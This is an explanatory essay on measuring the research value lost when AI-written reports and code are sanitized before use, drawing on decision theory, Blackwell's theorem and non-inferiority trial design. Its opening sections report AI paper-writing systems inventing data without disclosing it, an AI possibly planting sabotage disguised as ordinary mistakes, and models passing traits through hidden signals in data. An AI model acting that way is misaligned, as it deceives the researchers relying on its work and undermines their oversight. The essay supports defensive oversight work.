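# Measuring the research value lost when AI-generated artifacts are sanitized

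## What sanitizing an AI-written research artifact means and what it can damage

Sanitizing an AI-written research artifact means changing it before anyone uses it, to remove unwanted or hidden content. An artifact is anything an AI system produces as a result of research, such as a report, table, data file or program. People sanitize artifacts when they want to use the work but do not fully trust the system that did it. Sanitizing can also damage the work. A paraphrase can make a number less precise, rewriting a program can introduce a bug, and an editor can cut the remark that made the work useful.

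### Why anyone would sanitize

An AI research agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a program, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes running this loop on three separate computers: an inference server that runs the model, a scaffold server that tracks the task, and an execution server that runs the agent's code in a sandbox (an environment closed off from everything else). *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends giving an agent access only to the files its task requires and to no critical machines. Isolation limits what an agent can do while it works, but it does little about the report and code the agent produces, because someone deliberately takes them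 out of the sandbox.

The most likely flaw in an AI-written research artifact is an ordinary mistake. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that bugs are widespread and that functional bugs (the program does the wrong thing) are among the most common. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that write whole research papers. Both sometimes invented data or used only part of the data supplied, without disclosing this in the papers. Such problems are hard to notice from the paper alone. An automated auditor given only the papers classified them as flawed or sound with 51% accuracy, which is about chance, and reached 74% when it also had the logs and code. An AI system with aims of its own could also plant a flaw, and would presumably make it look like an ordinary mistake.

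Some of an artifact's content may be impossible for a human reader to detect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait such as a fondness for owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student acquired the trait, although the researchers had removed every reference to it. Code and mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. The effect requires the teacher and student to have the same base model or closely matched ones, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers caution that the traits they tested were simple.

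Subliminal learning may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open-weight models it depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. Changing the standing instructions also weakened it. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with and in 12.9% without them, against a baseline of 8.9%. Hidden signals like these probably matter most to someone who plans to train another model on the artifact. Errors and sabotage are the larger worry for someone who will read the report and run the code.

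### From cleaning files to changing content

The term "sanitization" comes from computer security. An older US National Security Agency guide to publishing PDF files used it for removing hidden data and dynamic content not meant for publication, such as the author's username or leftover editing comments. In *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, GCSB uses it for removing or altering active content "while leaving the original content as intact as possible". GCSB considers this less secure than conversion, which moves the content into another format, for example from a Word document to a PDF or from a spreadsheet to a plain file of comma-separated values. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* recommends "content disarm and reconstruction" for ordinary office files because scanners do not always catch the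 scripts hidden in them.

Converting the spreadsheet preserves its values but not its formulas. This doesn't affect someone who needs only the values, but anyone who opened the file to see how the author computed the averages no longer can.

In office files, the unwanted part is usually separate from the wanted part. Removing a macro (a small program stored inside a document) leaves the text unchanged. But a misleading claim in a research report is written in the same kind of sentences as the useful claims around it, and a planted flaw in a program is made of ordinary lines of code. Sanitizing a research artifact therefore requires changing the content that makes it valuable.

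### An invented example

Suppose an agent hands over a 3,000-word report, a results table and 2,000 lines of training code. It claims that a new learning-rate schedule raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8% in 8 runs, and that the gain may hold only for models under 1 billion parameters.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training changes them in many small steps, each intended to reduce the model's errors, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Training jumps over good parameter values if the steps are too large, and takes very long or gets stuck at poor values if they are too small. A learning-rate schedule is a rule for changing the step size during training, such as halving it after every ten passes through the data.

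A run is one training from start to finish. Two runs of the same program usually end at different accuracies, because the parameters start from different random values and the data arrive in a different order. The difference between two schedules is therefore an estimate. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) stresses the same point about comparisons between models. Here, "8 runs" means eight with the old schedule and eight with the new, so 71.0% and 72.8% are averages.

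Whether eight runs are enough depends on how much runs vary. Write σ for the standard deviation between runs of the same set-up and n for the number of runs on each side. Under the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm, an 80% chance of catching a real difference), and with the same spread on both sides, Huang's formula comes to

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

which for n = 8 is 1.4σ, or slightly more, since the approximation flatters small samples. Huang trained nine small image-recognition set-ups fifty times each and found σ between 0.13 and 0.69 percentage points. At the top of that range eight runs can detect a difference of about 1 point, and a gain of 1.8 is safe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a much noisier kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. There, one team would need about a hundred runs on each side to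 establish a 2-point gain. That implies a σ of roughly 5 points, at which eight runs can detect only differences of about 7, and a gain of 1.8 could easily be luck. So the words "in 8 runs", together with the spread in the results table, are part of the claim. Without them a reader cannot tell a finding from an accident.

The remark about model size matters as much, since it is not unusual for a gain to fade as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared optimizers, the procedures that determine how each training step changes the parameters. The best ones trained models of 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard choice, but models of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast.

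### Paraphrasing, trusted rewriting and re-implementation

The three operations differ in what they let through.

Paraphrasing restates a text in other words with the aim of keeping its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase also keeps any false claims. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested paraphrasing on outlines of 1,000 documents. Afterwards, a commercial detector of AI-written text labelled almost all the human-written outlines as AI, so the wording no longer showed who had written them. By a numerical measure of meaning, 99.2% of the items in the outlines were still closest to their own paraphrase. This is good evidence that the topic and gist survive, but weak evidence that details do, since an item can stay closest to its own paraphrase even after 72.8 has become 72.3.

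In trusted rewriting, a person or model trusted to act in good faith edits or rewrites the artifact. The model is usually weaker than the agent that wrote it, because people tend to have more reason to trust a less capable system. If an editor changes 60 of the agent's 2,000 lines, the other 1,940 reach the user as the agent wrote them, with their merits and any flaws the editor missed. Value may be lost in the 60 changed lines, particularly where the agent had a good reason for writing something that looked odd to a weaker programmer.

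Re-implementation means writing a program anew from a description of it or from its observed behaviour, without copying its code. Only information in the description or evident from the behaviour can reach the new program. This is the strongest barrier of the three for code, and it discards the most. If the description includes the learning rate's rise and later fall but omits that the rise lasts 500 steps, the new programmer will choose some other number and may never learn that it mattered. Mistakes in the description still carry over into the new program.

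As with files, rebuilding an artifact more thoroughly should remove more of the unwanted content, but it also puts more of the wanted content at risk. This is only a tendency, because a careless paraphrase can do more harm than a careful re-implementation.

### Lost accuracy, introduced bugs and dropped insights

Sanitizing loses accuracy when the new version states something false, or something vaguer than the original did. For example, a paraphraser might write that "the schedule raised accuracy by 1.8%" when the agent reported a gain of 1.8 percentage points, from 71.0% to 72.8%. A 1.8% increase would only bring accuracy to 72.3%, so this small change in wording understates the gain by more than a quarter.

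An introduced bug is a fault in the sanitized program that the original did not have. For example, a training program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, calls one command to update the parameters (`optimizer.step()`) and another to move to the next learning rate (`lr_scheduler.step()`). If a rewriter swaps the two, PyTorch skips the first learning rate in the schedule and prints a warning, but training continues. This makes little difference if the schedule changes at every one of 100,000 steps. But if the program was written only to test a schedule that changes once per pass through the data and starts with a deliberately low learning rate, the swap removes the whole low-rate pass, and the program no longer tests the intended schedule.

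Sanitizing can remove an insight from a text even if everything left in it is true. An insight is a finding, explanation or detail that changes what a competent researcher does next. If an editor deletes "perhaps only for models under 1 billion parameters", the rest of the claim remains, but a team with a 7-billion-parameter model may spend money on a gain that the agent had reason to doubt. Editors who want a shorter text are especially likely to cut hedges, which look like padding, and remarks about method. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison made halfway can pick the wrong one. A summary that kept their rankings but dropped that remark would be accurate, but its readers could still make that mistake.

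The value lost to sanitization is how much worse a user's decisions or later work turn out with the sanitized version than with the original.

### Visible failures and silent errors

Some damage is obvious, such as a program that stops with an error message, an empty table column, or two paragraphs that contradict each other. Somebody notices and repairs it, and the main loss is time. A silent error is damage that passes the checks in place and reaches the user unnoticed. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes a similar distinction between crash bugs, which end in a crash, an exception or a program that hangs, and silent bugs, which make a program behave wrongly without any such sign. Under the definition used here, whether an error is silent also depends on the checks, so the swapped PyTorch commands are a silent error only for a team that doesn't read warnings.

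Silent bugs are common in training code. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reported PyTorch problems, of which 13 stop the program, 9 are silent, and 6 are questions rather than bugs. Most of the silent bugs are in the code around the model, where a tool that tests only the model cannot find them. For example, one program shuffled the inputs and their labels independently, so the model learned from wrong answers. Expert maintenance does not rule out silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) reports three previously unknown ones in the latest stable releases of two training libraries, Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

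Such faults are hard to catch in research code because nobody knows beforehand what the right output is. If a bug in the rewritten program lowers the new schedule's accuracy to 71.9%, the user will conclude that the schedule gives half the promised gain, which is a believable result, and will plan the next experiment around it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) documents how such errors accumulate when coding agents work through chains of twenty requests. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had missed. A single outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss.

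Someone has to supply that message, and the rewriter is poorly suited to do it, since the agents in that study could barely tell right from wrong when asked to review work. Repeating the rewrite and looking for agreement is also unreliable. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had GPT-5, by now an older model, attempt each of 50 programming tasks five times. On 19 of them it submitted a confident-looking fix every time, and every fix failed. Such consistently wrong fixes also tended to resemble one another, because the model kept misreading the task in the same way. Those agents were repairing software rather than sanitizing it, but a model that rewrites a training program could also make the same misreading each time. A fluent report or a program that runs to the end is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone missing. Because the original still exists, evaluators can get better evidence by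 running both programs in a sandbox, or giving the two reports to different readers, and comparing the results.

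## Defining the value that is lost

One way to measure the damage is to count the errors in the sanitized version and weight them by how serious they look. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues did this while building a system that rewrites difficult texts in plainer language (*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, 2025). Their automated checker gave 2 points for a missing claim, 1 for lost specificity and 4 for an untrue addition. They chose these weights by judgement.

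A score like this is useful for comparing rewrites, but it is the same for every reader. A rewrite that drops the agent's remark about model size would lose 2 points for one missing claim, although the remark matters to the team with the 7-billion-parameter model and not to a team training a 300-million-parameter model.

### Value through decisions

Decision theory values information by how much it improves a decision. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) works through the case of a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. If the company knew the lowest competing bid, it could bid just below it, or stay out if the job would lose money at that price. The information is worth the company's expected profit when it bids with this knowledge, minus its expected profit from its best bid without it. Information that the company already has, or that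 would not change its bid, is worth nothing.

The same idea gives a definition of the value lost to sanitizing:

value lost = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | X) ] − E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | Y) ]

Here X is the original and Y is the sanitized version. The letter s stands for the state of the world, such as whether the new schedule works, and a stands for an action, such as adopting the schedule or following a whole research plan. The payoff u(a, s) is what the user gets from action a in state s, in money, computing time or any other unit. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

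The inner part, E(u(a, s) | X), is the payoff the user should expect from action a after reading X, and maxₐ is the highest such payoff over all actions. The outer E averages over all the reports the user might have received, because nobody knows beforehand whether a report will be favourable. The first half of the formula is therefore the expected payoff of acting as well as possible on the original, and the second half is the expected payoff of doing so on the sanitized version.

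### Adopting the schedule

Suppose a team must decide whether to adopt the schedule. Adopting it pays +100 if the agent's claim is true and −60 if it is false, and declining pays 0. The team gives the claim even odds. Without any report, adopting is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

which beats declining, so the team adopts.

Now suppose the team has a report that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Half of such reports will be favourable. After a favourable report, adopting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84. After an unfavourable one, it is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 60 = −44, so the team declines and gets 0. The average is 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 0 = 42, which is 22 more than without the report.

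If sanitizing leaves a report that is right only 70% of the time, adopting is worth 52 after a favourable report and −12 after an unfavourable one. The team still follows the report, but the average is now 26, so the report adds 6 and sanitizing has reduced its value by 16.

If the report is 60% accurate, adopting has an expected payoff of 36 after a favourable report and 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 after an unfavourable one. The team therefore adopts either way, and its average payoff is 20, the same as without a report, even though the report is more accurate than chance.

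The break-even accuracy is the point at which an unfavourable report just stops the team from adopting. With accuracy q, that is where

100 × (1 − q) − 60 × q = 0

which gives q = 100/160, or 62.5%. Above this point the average payoff is 80q − 30, so each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.8. Below it, further damage costs this team nothing, because the report has no value left to lose. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't translate into a fixed loss. Ten points cost 8 between 90% and 80%, 6 between 70% and 60%, and nothing between 60% and 50%.

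### Why an ideal user cannot gain from a processed copy

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined one source of information, X, as at least as informative as another, Y, if someone with X can do at least as well as someone with Y in any decision problem. He proved that this holds whenever Y can be produced by processing X, even if the processing adds random changes. A processed copy therefore cannot be worth more than its source to an ideal user, someone who draws every correct conclusion from what they read and then takes the best action.

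QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that whoever holds the better source can imitate the worse one. Suppose a careless sanitizer reverses the verdict in a random quarter of reports that are right 90% of the time. The sanitized reports are right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. A team with the original reports could do the same by tossing two coins for each report and reversing the verdict whenever both land heads. It would then get 26, but it has no reason to do this because it can get 42 by using the reports unchanged.

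Conversely, if X is at least as good as Y for every user, then Y can be produced from X. Blackwell at first proved this only for cases with two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for sources with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction. Suppose one sanitizer keeps the exact accuracies and drops the remark about model size, while another keeps the remark and rounds the accuracies. Nobody can reconstruct either version from the other, so each is better for some users, and no ranking of the two sanitizers will be right for everyone.

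Blackwell's result applies only if the sanitizer works from the original alone. A trusted rewriter who runs the experiment eight more times, or who knows of a fault in the dataset, adds information missing from the original. The new version can then be worth more than the original, even to an ideal user.

### Why real readers sometimes gain

Readers have limited time, skill and computing power, so a copy with less information may still be more useful to them. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing data cannot create information but can reduce noise and make a calculation manageable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what its user can compute, and under this definition processing can create it.

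*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games from the rules alone. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a user with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about chess from the trained program, but everyone else would learn a great deal. Repairing a bug is similar. An ideal user would have spotted the fault in the agent's 2,000 lines and allowed for it, but a real user will probably just run the program, and will get a better result if the rewriter has fixed it.

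Experimental evidence also suggests that rewriting can help. Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, simplified ones or both, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the content. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. For biomedical articles the gain was 14.6 percentage points. But the study excluded anyone with an educational background in the subject, so I would not expect gains this large among researchers reading reports in their own field.

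A small change to the adoption example shows how the sign of the loss can flip. Suppose the original report is right 90% of the time, but is so dense that the team misreads its verdict a quarter of the time. The team then acts on the right verdict only 70% of the time and gets 26. With a clearer rewrite that is right 80% of the time and never misread, the team gets 34. The team therefore gains 8 from the rewrite, but an ideal reader would lose 8, having got 42 from the original.

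Readers can also trust a report too much. If the team believes that a sanitized report is still 90% reliable when it is only 60% reliable, it will follow every verdict and get 80 × 0.6 − 30 = 18. That is less than the 20 it would have had with no report, so a silent error can do more harm than deleting the report. Even an accurate report can do harm if readers count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI system's advice as independent of their own evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. Under some conditions, these people make worse decisions with the advice than without it.

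For real readers, the value lost is the average payoff of the choices they actually make with the original, minus the average payoff of the choices they make with the sanitized version. Evaluators have to allow this difference to be negative. Rounding negative results up to zero would hide real improvements and make chance variation look like a loss. If a harmless rewrite comes out 5 worse in half the comparisons and 5 better in the other half, the true average loss is 0, but rounding would make it 2.5.

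### Choosing the reference point

The definition compares the sanitized version with the original, but it is also useful to compare the sanitized version with having no artifact and with having people redo the work. To see how these comparisons differ, suppose sanitizing the report costs 2 in staff time, leaving 26 − 2 = 24. Suppose also that the team's own researchers could investigate the schedule at a cost of 5 and would be right 80% of the time, leaving 34 − 5 = 29.

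| Reference point | Question it answers | Result for the sanitized report |
|---|---|---|
| The original (42) | How much does sanitizing cost? | 18 worse: 16 in lost value and 2 in staff time |
| No artifact (20) | Is the sanitized report worth having? | 4 better |
| People redo the work (29) | Should the team use the AI system for this at all? | 5 worse |

All three results are correct, but they support different decisions. Someone choosing between a light paraphrase and a full rewrite needs the comparison with the original. Someone who has already ruled out using the original needs the other two comparisons, which in this case show that the sanitized report is better than nothing but worse than relying on the team's own researchers.

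The reference point matters even more for percentages. The sanitized report keeps 26 of the original 42, or 62%. But the team would have had 20 without any report, so the sanitized version keeps only 6 of the 22 that the original added, or 27%. The difference between the two reports is 16 either way, so it is safer to report that difference, or at least to state what counts as zero.

Evaluators also need to decide whether the originals may contain sabotage. Suppose the agent deliberately reversed the verdict in one report in ten, and the other nine are right 90% of the time. The originals are then right 81% of the time and worth 34.8. If sanitizing removes the sabotage and leaves every report right 70% of the time, the measured loss is 8.8, even though the loss on honest reports is still 16. Evaluators who want to measure the damage to honest work should therefore use honest originals and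 count the protection against sabotage separately.

*Information Systems in Management Science* defines the value of information as the business outcome with it minus the outcome without it, and warns that applying this definition to real situations is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A company that buys a market forecast never learns how it would have done without one. Sanitizing is easier to study in this respect because the original artifact is still available for comparison, but it remains hard to assign a payoff to a research decision.

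### The same rewrite for different users

How much value a rewrite loses depends on what its reader already knows. *Know Your Audience* (2024) tested summaries of scientific work at several levels of complexity. The simplest summaries helped people new to a topic the most, but people familiar with the topic skipped more sections in the simplest summaries than in the complex ones.

The value lost depends on payoffs and prior knowledge, even if everyone reads equally well. In the table below, five teams receive the same report, which sanitizing has reduced from 90% to 70% accuracy. Four teams start from even odds, and one is already 95% sure.

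| Team | Payoff if true / false | No report | Original | Sanitized | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team in the example | +100 / −60 | 20 | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| Failure costs more | +100 / −140 | 0 | 38 | 14 | 24 |
| Failure costs little | +100 / −5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Already 95% sure of the claim | +100 / −60 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Failure is ruinous, but the team has its own test | +100 / −900 | 0 | 27 | 1 | 26 |

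The two teams that lose nothing would adopt the schedule whatever the report concluded, so an evaluator who tested the rewrite only on them would find it harmless.

The team facing ruin needs to be more than 90% sure before it adopts. Its own test is right 80% of the time, which is not enough, and the original report alone would only bring it to break-even. But if the test and the report make their mistakes independently and both are favourable, the claim is about 97% likely to be true and adopting is worthwhile. With the sanitized report, two favourable results make the team only about 90.3% sure, so almost all of the gain disappears. Amin and colleagues prove that information can be worth any multiple of its stand-alone value, however large, to someone who already holds complementary evidence.

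Evaluators therefore need to specify the user and the decision that each loss figure applies to. For an artifact with many users, such as a shared training library, they also need to know roughly how many users of each kind there are before they can add up the losses.

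## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

Once evaluators have settled on a user and a decision, they can measure the loss by letting some people work from the originals and others from the sanitized versions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose clean artifacts, meaning ones free of errors and sabotage.
2. Write down which claims, numbers and behaviours must survive.
3. Sanitize the artifacts in the same way as in practice.
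4. Give each version to people or programs that have not seen the other one.
5. Compare the results artifact by artifact.

### Clean originals and a fixed list

If the original correctly gives an accuracy of 72.8%, any other figure in the sanitized version is damage. But if the training logs show 72.3%, a rewriter who changes the figure to 72.3% has corrected it, and a comparison with the original would count the correction as an error. Mistakes in the original can also hide damage. If a fault makes the original program report the same accuracy however training went, the rewritten program's result will match it even if the rewriter has ruined the training code.

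Evaluators can get clean artifacts by checking reports against the logs and rerunning the code, or by using published work that other people have reproduced. However, a language model that was trained on the published work may fill in details that sanitizing removed.

For the learning-rate report, the list in step 2 would include both accuracies, the eight runs on each side and the remark about models under 1 billion parameters. For the code, it would include the learning rate at every training step. Each entry needs a tolerance that determines, for example, whether "about 73%" is close enough to 72.8%. Evaluators should finish the list before anyone sanitizes the artifacts, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss whatever was lost as unimportant.

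Researchers should also fix the scoring rules in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored one model's answers to a set of maths problems under two rules for picking out the final answer. Accuracy for the same answers was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other.

Someone other than the rewriter should write the list and the checks. A rewriter who thinks the 500-step rise in the learning rate is minor may drop it from the program and also fail to test for it, so the damaged program passes. The rewriter also shouldn't see the list, or they will take more care with the listed items than with everything else.

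### The repeat measurement and the noise floor

The comparison needs three groups of measurements: one for the original, one for the sanitized version, and a second for the unchanged original. Results can differ even without sanitization, because two researchers given the same report will often plan different experiments and because training runs vary. The difference between the two groups for the original is the noise floor.

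Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured how much a model's answers vary between runs while studying a similar problem, whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run also make it worse. They first ran an unchanged model twice with the same command. On 1.3% of the questions, its answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the hardware or the supporting software, which in theory makes no difference, raised this to as much as 2.8%. Without these repeat runs, an evaluator could easily have mistaken such variation for damage to the model.

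The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. In the simple rerun, gains and losses nearly cancelled, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. One of the cheaper versions changed the result on 8.7% of questions with no detectable loss of accuracy. Another changed the result on 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

For each sanitized artifact, evaluators can calculate the difference in payoff between the original and sanitized versions, then average these differences. This pairing removes much of the variation between artifacts, because a report on an easy problem tends to lead to good decisions in either version.

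*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, and their scores are treated as separate samples, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Having several readers for each version should help in the same way, but it only reduces the noise from differences between readers. Evaluators need more artifacts to reduce the noise from which ones they happened to pick.

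### Why each reader should see only one version

Someone who has read the original knows that the gain may not hold above 1 billion parameters. If they then read a sanitized version that omits this caveat, they will probably still take it into account, so removing it will appear to have made no difference.

Radiologists face a similar problem when they compare two kinds of scan of the same patient. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) found that 15 of the 68 experiments that memory could have affected showed the scans in an order that might create bias. The usual remedies are to have half the readers start with one kind of scan and half with the other, and to leave a gap between readings. The median gap in these experiments was 14 days.

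These remedies suit scans better than research reports. A radiologist may forget one scan among many, but a researcher is likely to remember a surprising finding. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) explain that waiting often doesn't solve this problem in software experiments because participants would have to unlearn what they were taught. Of the 67 experiments they reviewed in which each person tried every treatment, only about 3% accounted for this carryover in the analysis.

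Alternating the order still underestimates the loss, because the original usually contains everything in the sanitized version and more. Suppose sanitizing lowers fresh readers' scores by 10 points. Readers who see the original first remember what the sanitized version lacks, so their scores don't drop, while those who see the sanitized version first show the full 10-point difference. The measured average is 5 points, half the true loss.

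It is safer for every artifact to have readers in all three arms, while each reader sees any given artifact only once. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a related split-plot design, in which each reader works with only one type of test. That prevents carryover, but one arm could end up with the better readers. Rotating the arms reduces this risk:

| Readers | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
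|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Original | Original (repeat) | Sanitized |
| Group B | Original (repeat) | Sanitized | Original |
| Group C | Sanitized | Original | Original (repeat) |

Evaluators should randomly assign people to groups, hide which version each person has, and choose reports on unrelated topics so that one report does not reveal what is missing from another.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) offers a good model for testing code. One group of developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New developers then each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. The researchers measured how long this took and how good the result was. To test sanitizing, evaluators could give developers either an original program or its sanitized version. This measures what people can do with the code,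 which is closer to its value than their opinion of it.

Carryover is easier to avoid with language models than with people. As Wang points out, people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, but a model can produce independent answers to the same question. The same model can therefore use both versions if evaluators run it in separate sessions with no shared memory.

### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

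Borg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how quickly or how well developers extended the two kinds of program. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that nothing was lost. Borg and colleagues claimed only that they had not detected a systematic advantage or disadvantage.

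Drug companies have the same difficulty when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. They use non-inferiority tests. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers these tests for the United States, and the European regulator EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains the method in detail. To use it for sanitizing, evaluators must fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept, before the experiment. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average loss, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Sanitizing passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

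Suppose the margin is 4, in the payoff units of the earlier example, and the losses on individual artifacts have a standard deviation of 20. Three experiments might give these results:

| Artifacts | Average loss | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | −5 to 11 | No | No |
| 400 | 1 | −1 to 3 | No | Yes |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Yes | Yes |

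The first experiment found no significant loss, but its result is compatible with a loss of 10. The third detected a loss and showed that it was small enough to accept.

The margin should depend on how the loss would affect the user. In the earlier example, the original report was worth 42, sanitizing it took staff time worth 2, and having the team's own researchers do the work was worth 29. The sanitized report is therefore not worth using if it loses more than 42 − 2 − 29 = 11. A team would want a margin well below this, such as 4.

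*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a known noise floor as one possible basis for the margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction of the natural variation among human annotators. I think this is a poor basis for judging sanitizing, because careless readers would raise the noise floor and make a larger loss acceptable. The noise floor is more useful for working out how many artifacts the test needs.

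That number is roughly

n ≈ (2.8 × s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and m is the margin. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true loss is zero, and a 2.5% chance of passing if the true loss equals the margin. With s = 20 and m = 4, evaluators need 196 artifacts. Halving the margin quadruples this to 784. If the true loss is 1, only 3 units separate it from the margin of 4, and the number rises from 196 to about 349.

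Singh uses a similar formula for tests with right and wrong answers. The number of questions required depends on how often the two versions disagree, not on how difficult the questions are. For compressed language models, a hard science test needed 749 questions to establish equivalence within 2 points, while an easier general-knowledge test needed 2,164 because more of its answers changed.

A test with 196 artifacts and three arms takes at least 588 readings, which few teams could afford with expert readers. EMA warns against choosing an arbitrary margin just because a feasible trial could meet it. If the affordable experiment is too small, evaluators should report the interval and say they can't rule out an unacceptable loss. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no margin declared in advance for any of them.

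### How many checks a rare failure takes

A test of the average loss may contain too few artifacts to reveal a rare failure. If sanitizing silently damages 5% of artifacts, the chance that n randomly chosen artifacts are all undamaged is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so evaluators need to check 59 artifacts for a 95% chance of encountering at least one that is damaged. They need 29 if the damage rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

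One failure is too few to estimate the failure rate. One failure in 59 checks is compatible with a true rate from less than 0.1% to about 9%.

Finding no failures leaves some doubt too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. If there are no events in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n. After 100 checks without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.5%.

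These figures assume that a check always detects damage. If it catches only 60% of damaged artifacts, a 5% damage rate looks like 3%, and evaluators need 99 checks instead of 59. Even if 100 checks found no damage, the true rate could still be about 5%. Repeating the usual checks on more artifacts won't find silent errors, so evaluators need a more thorough method for the sample, such as having an expert compare every claim with the original.

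### Easy samples and misleading averages

Even a large sample can miss the damage if it contains only easy artifacts. Almost any paraphrase may preserve a short report with one clear result, but a long report with several conditions on its conclusions may be harder to preserve. Assay sensitivity is EMA's term for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Low sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so in a non-inferiority test it increases the risk of approving something harmful.

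Drug trials can include a placebo group to check that they are able to detect a drug's effect. For research artifacts, evaluators could add a fourth group that does the task with no artifact. If people with the original do no better than this group, the task cannot reveal lost value. Evaluators could also introduce a known fault into a few copies, such as by removing a remark about model size, and check whether the results get worse.

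Choosing only difficult artifacts is an efficient way to look for damage, but it exaggerates the average. Suppose 80% of a team's reports are simple and lose 1 each, while 20% are complex and lose 16 each. The average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. A sample of only complex reports would give 16, a sample of only simple ones would give 1, and an equal mix would give 8.5 unless the evaluators weighted each kind by how common it is. Evaluators should therefore say how they chose the sample. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found that 34 radiology studies had selected their cases by extra criteria, such as difficulty, and only 18 stated explicitly how.

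Averages can also hide large changes that cancel out. Singh examined 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had exactly the same overall score. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

A research team may worry more about a few very large losses than about many small ones. Suppose 8 of 400 sanitized reports lose 100 each and the others lose nothing. The average loss is 2, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4. That is below a margin of 4, so sanitizing passes. It would also pass if every report lost 2, but a team might accept that and still refuse a 2% chance of a disastrous decision. Evaluators should therefore set a separate limit on severe failures in advance and examine each one, since all eight may have the same cause, such as a table layout that the sanitizer misreads.

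## Checking paraphrased prose for lost accuracy

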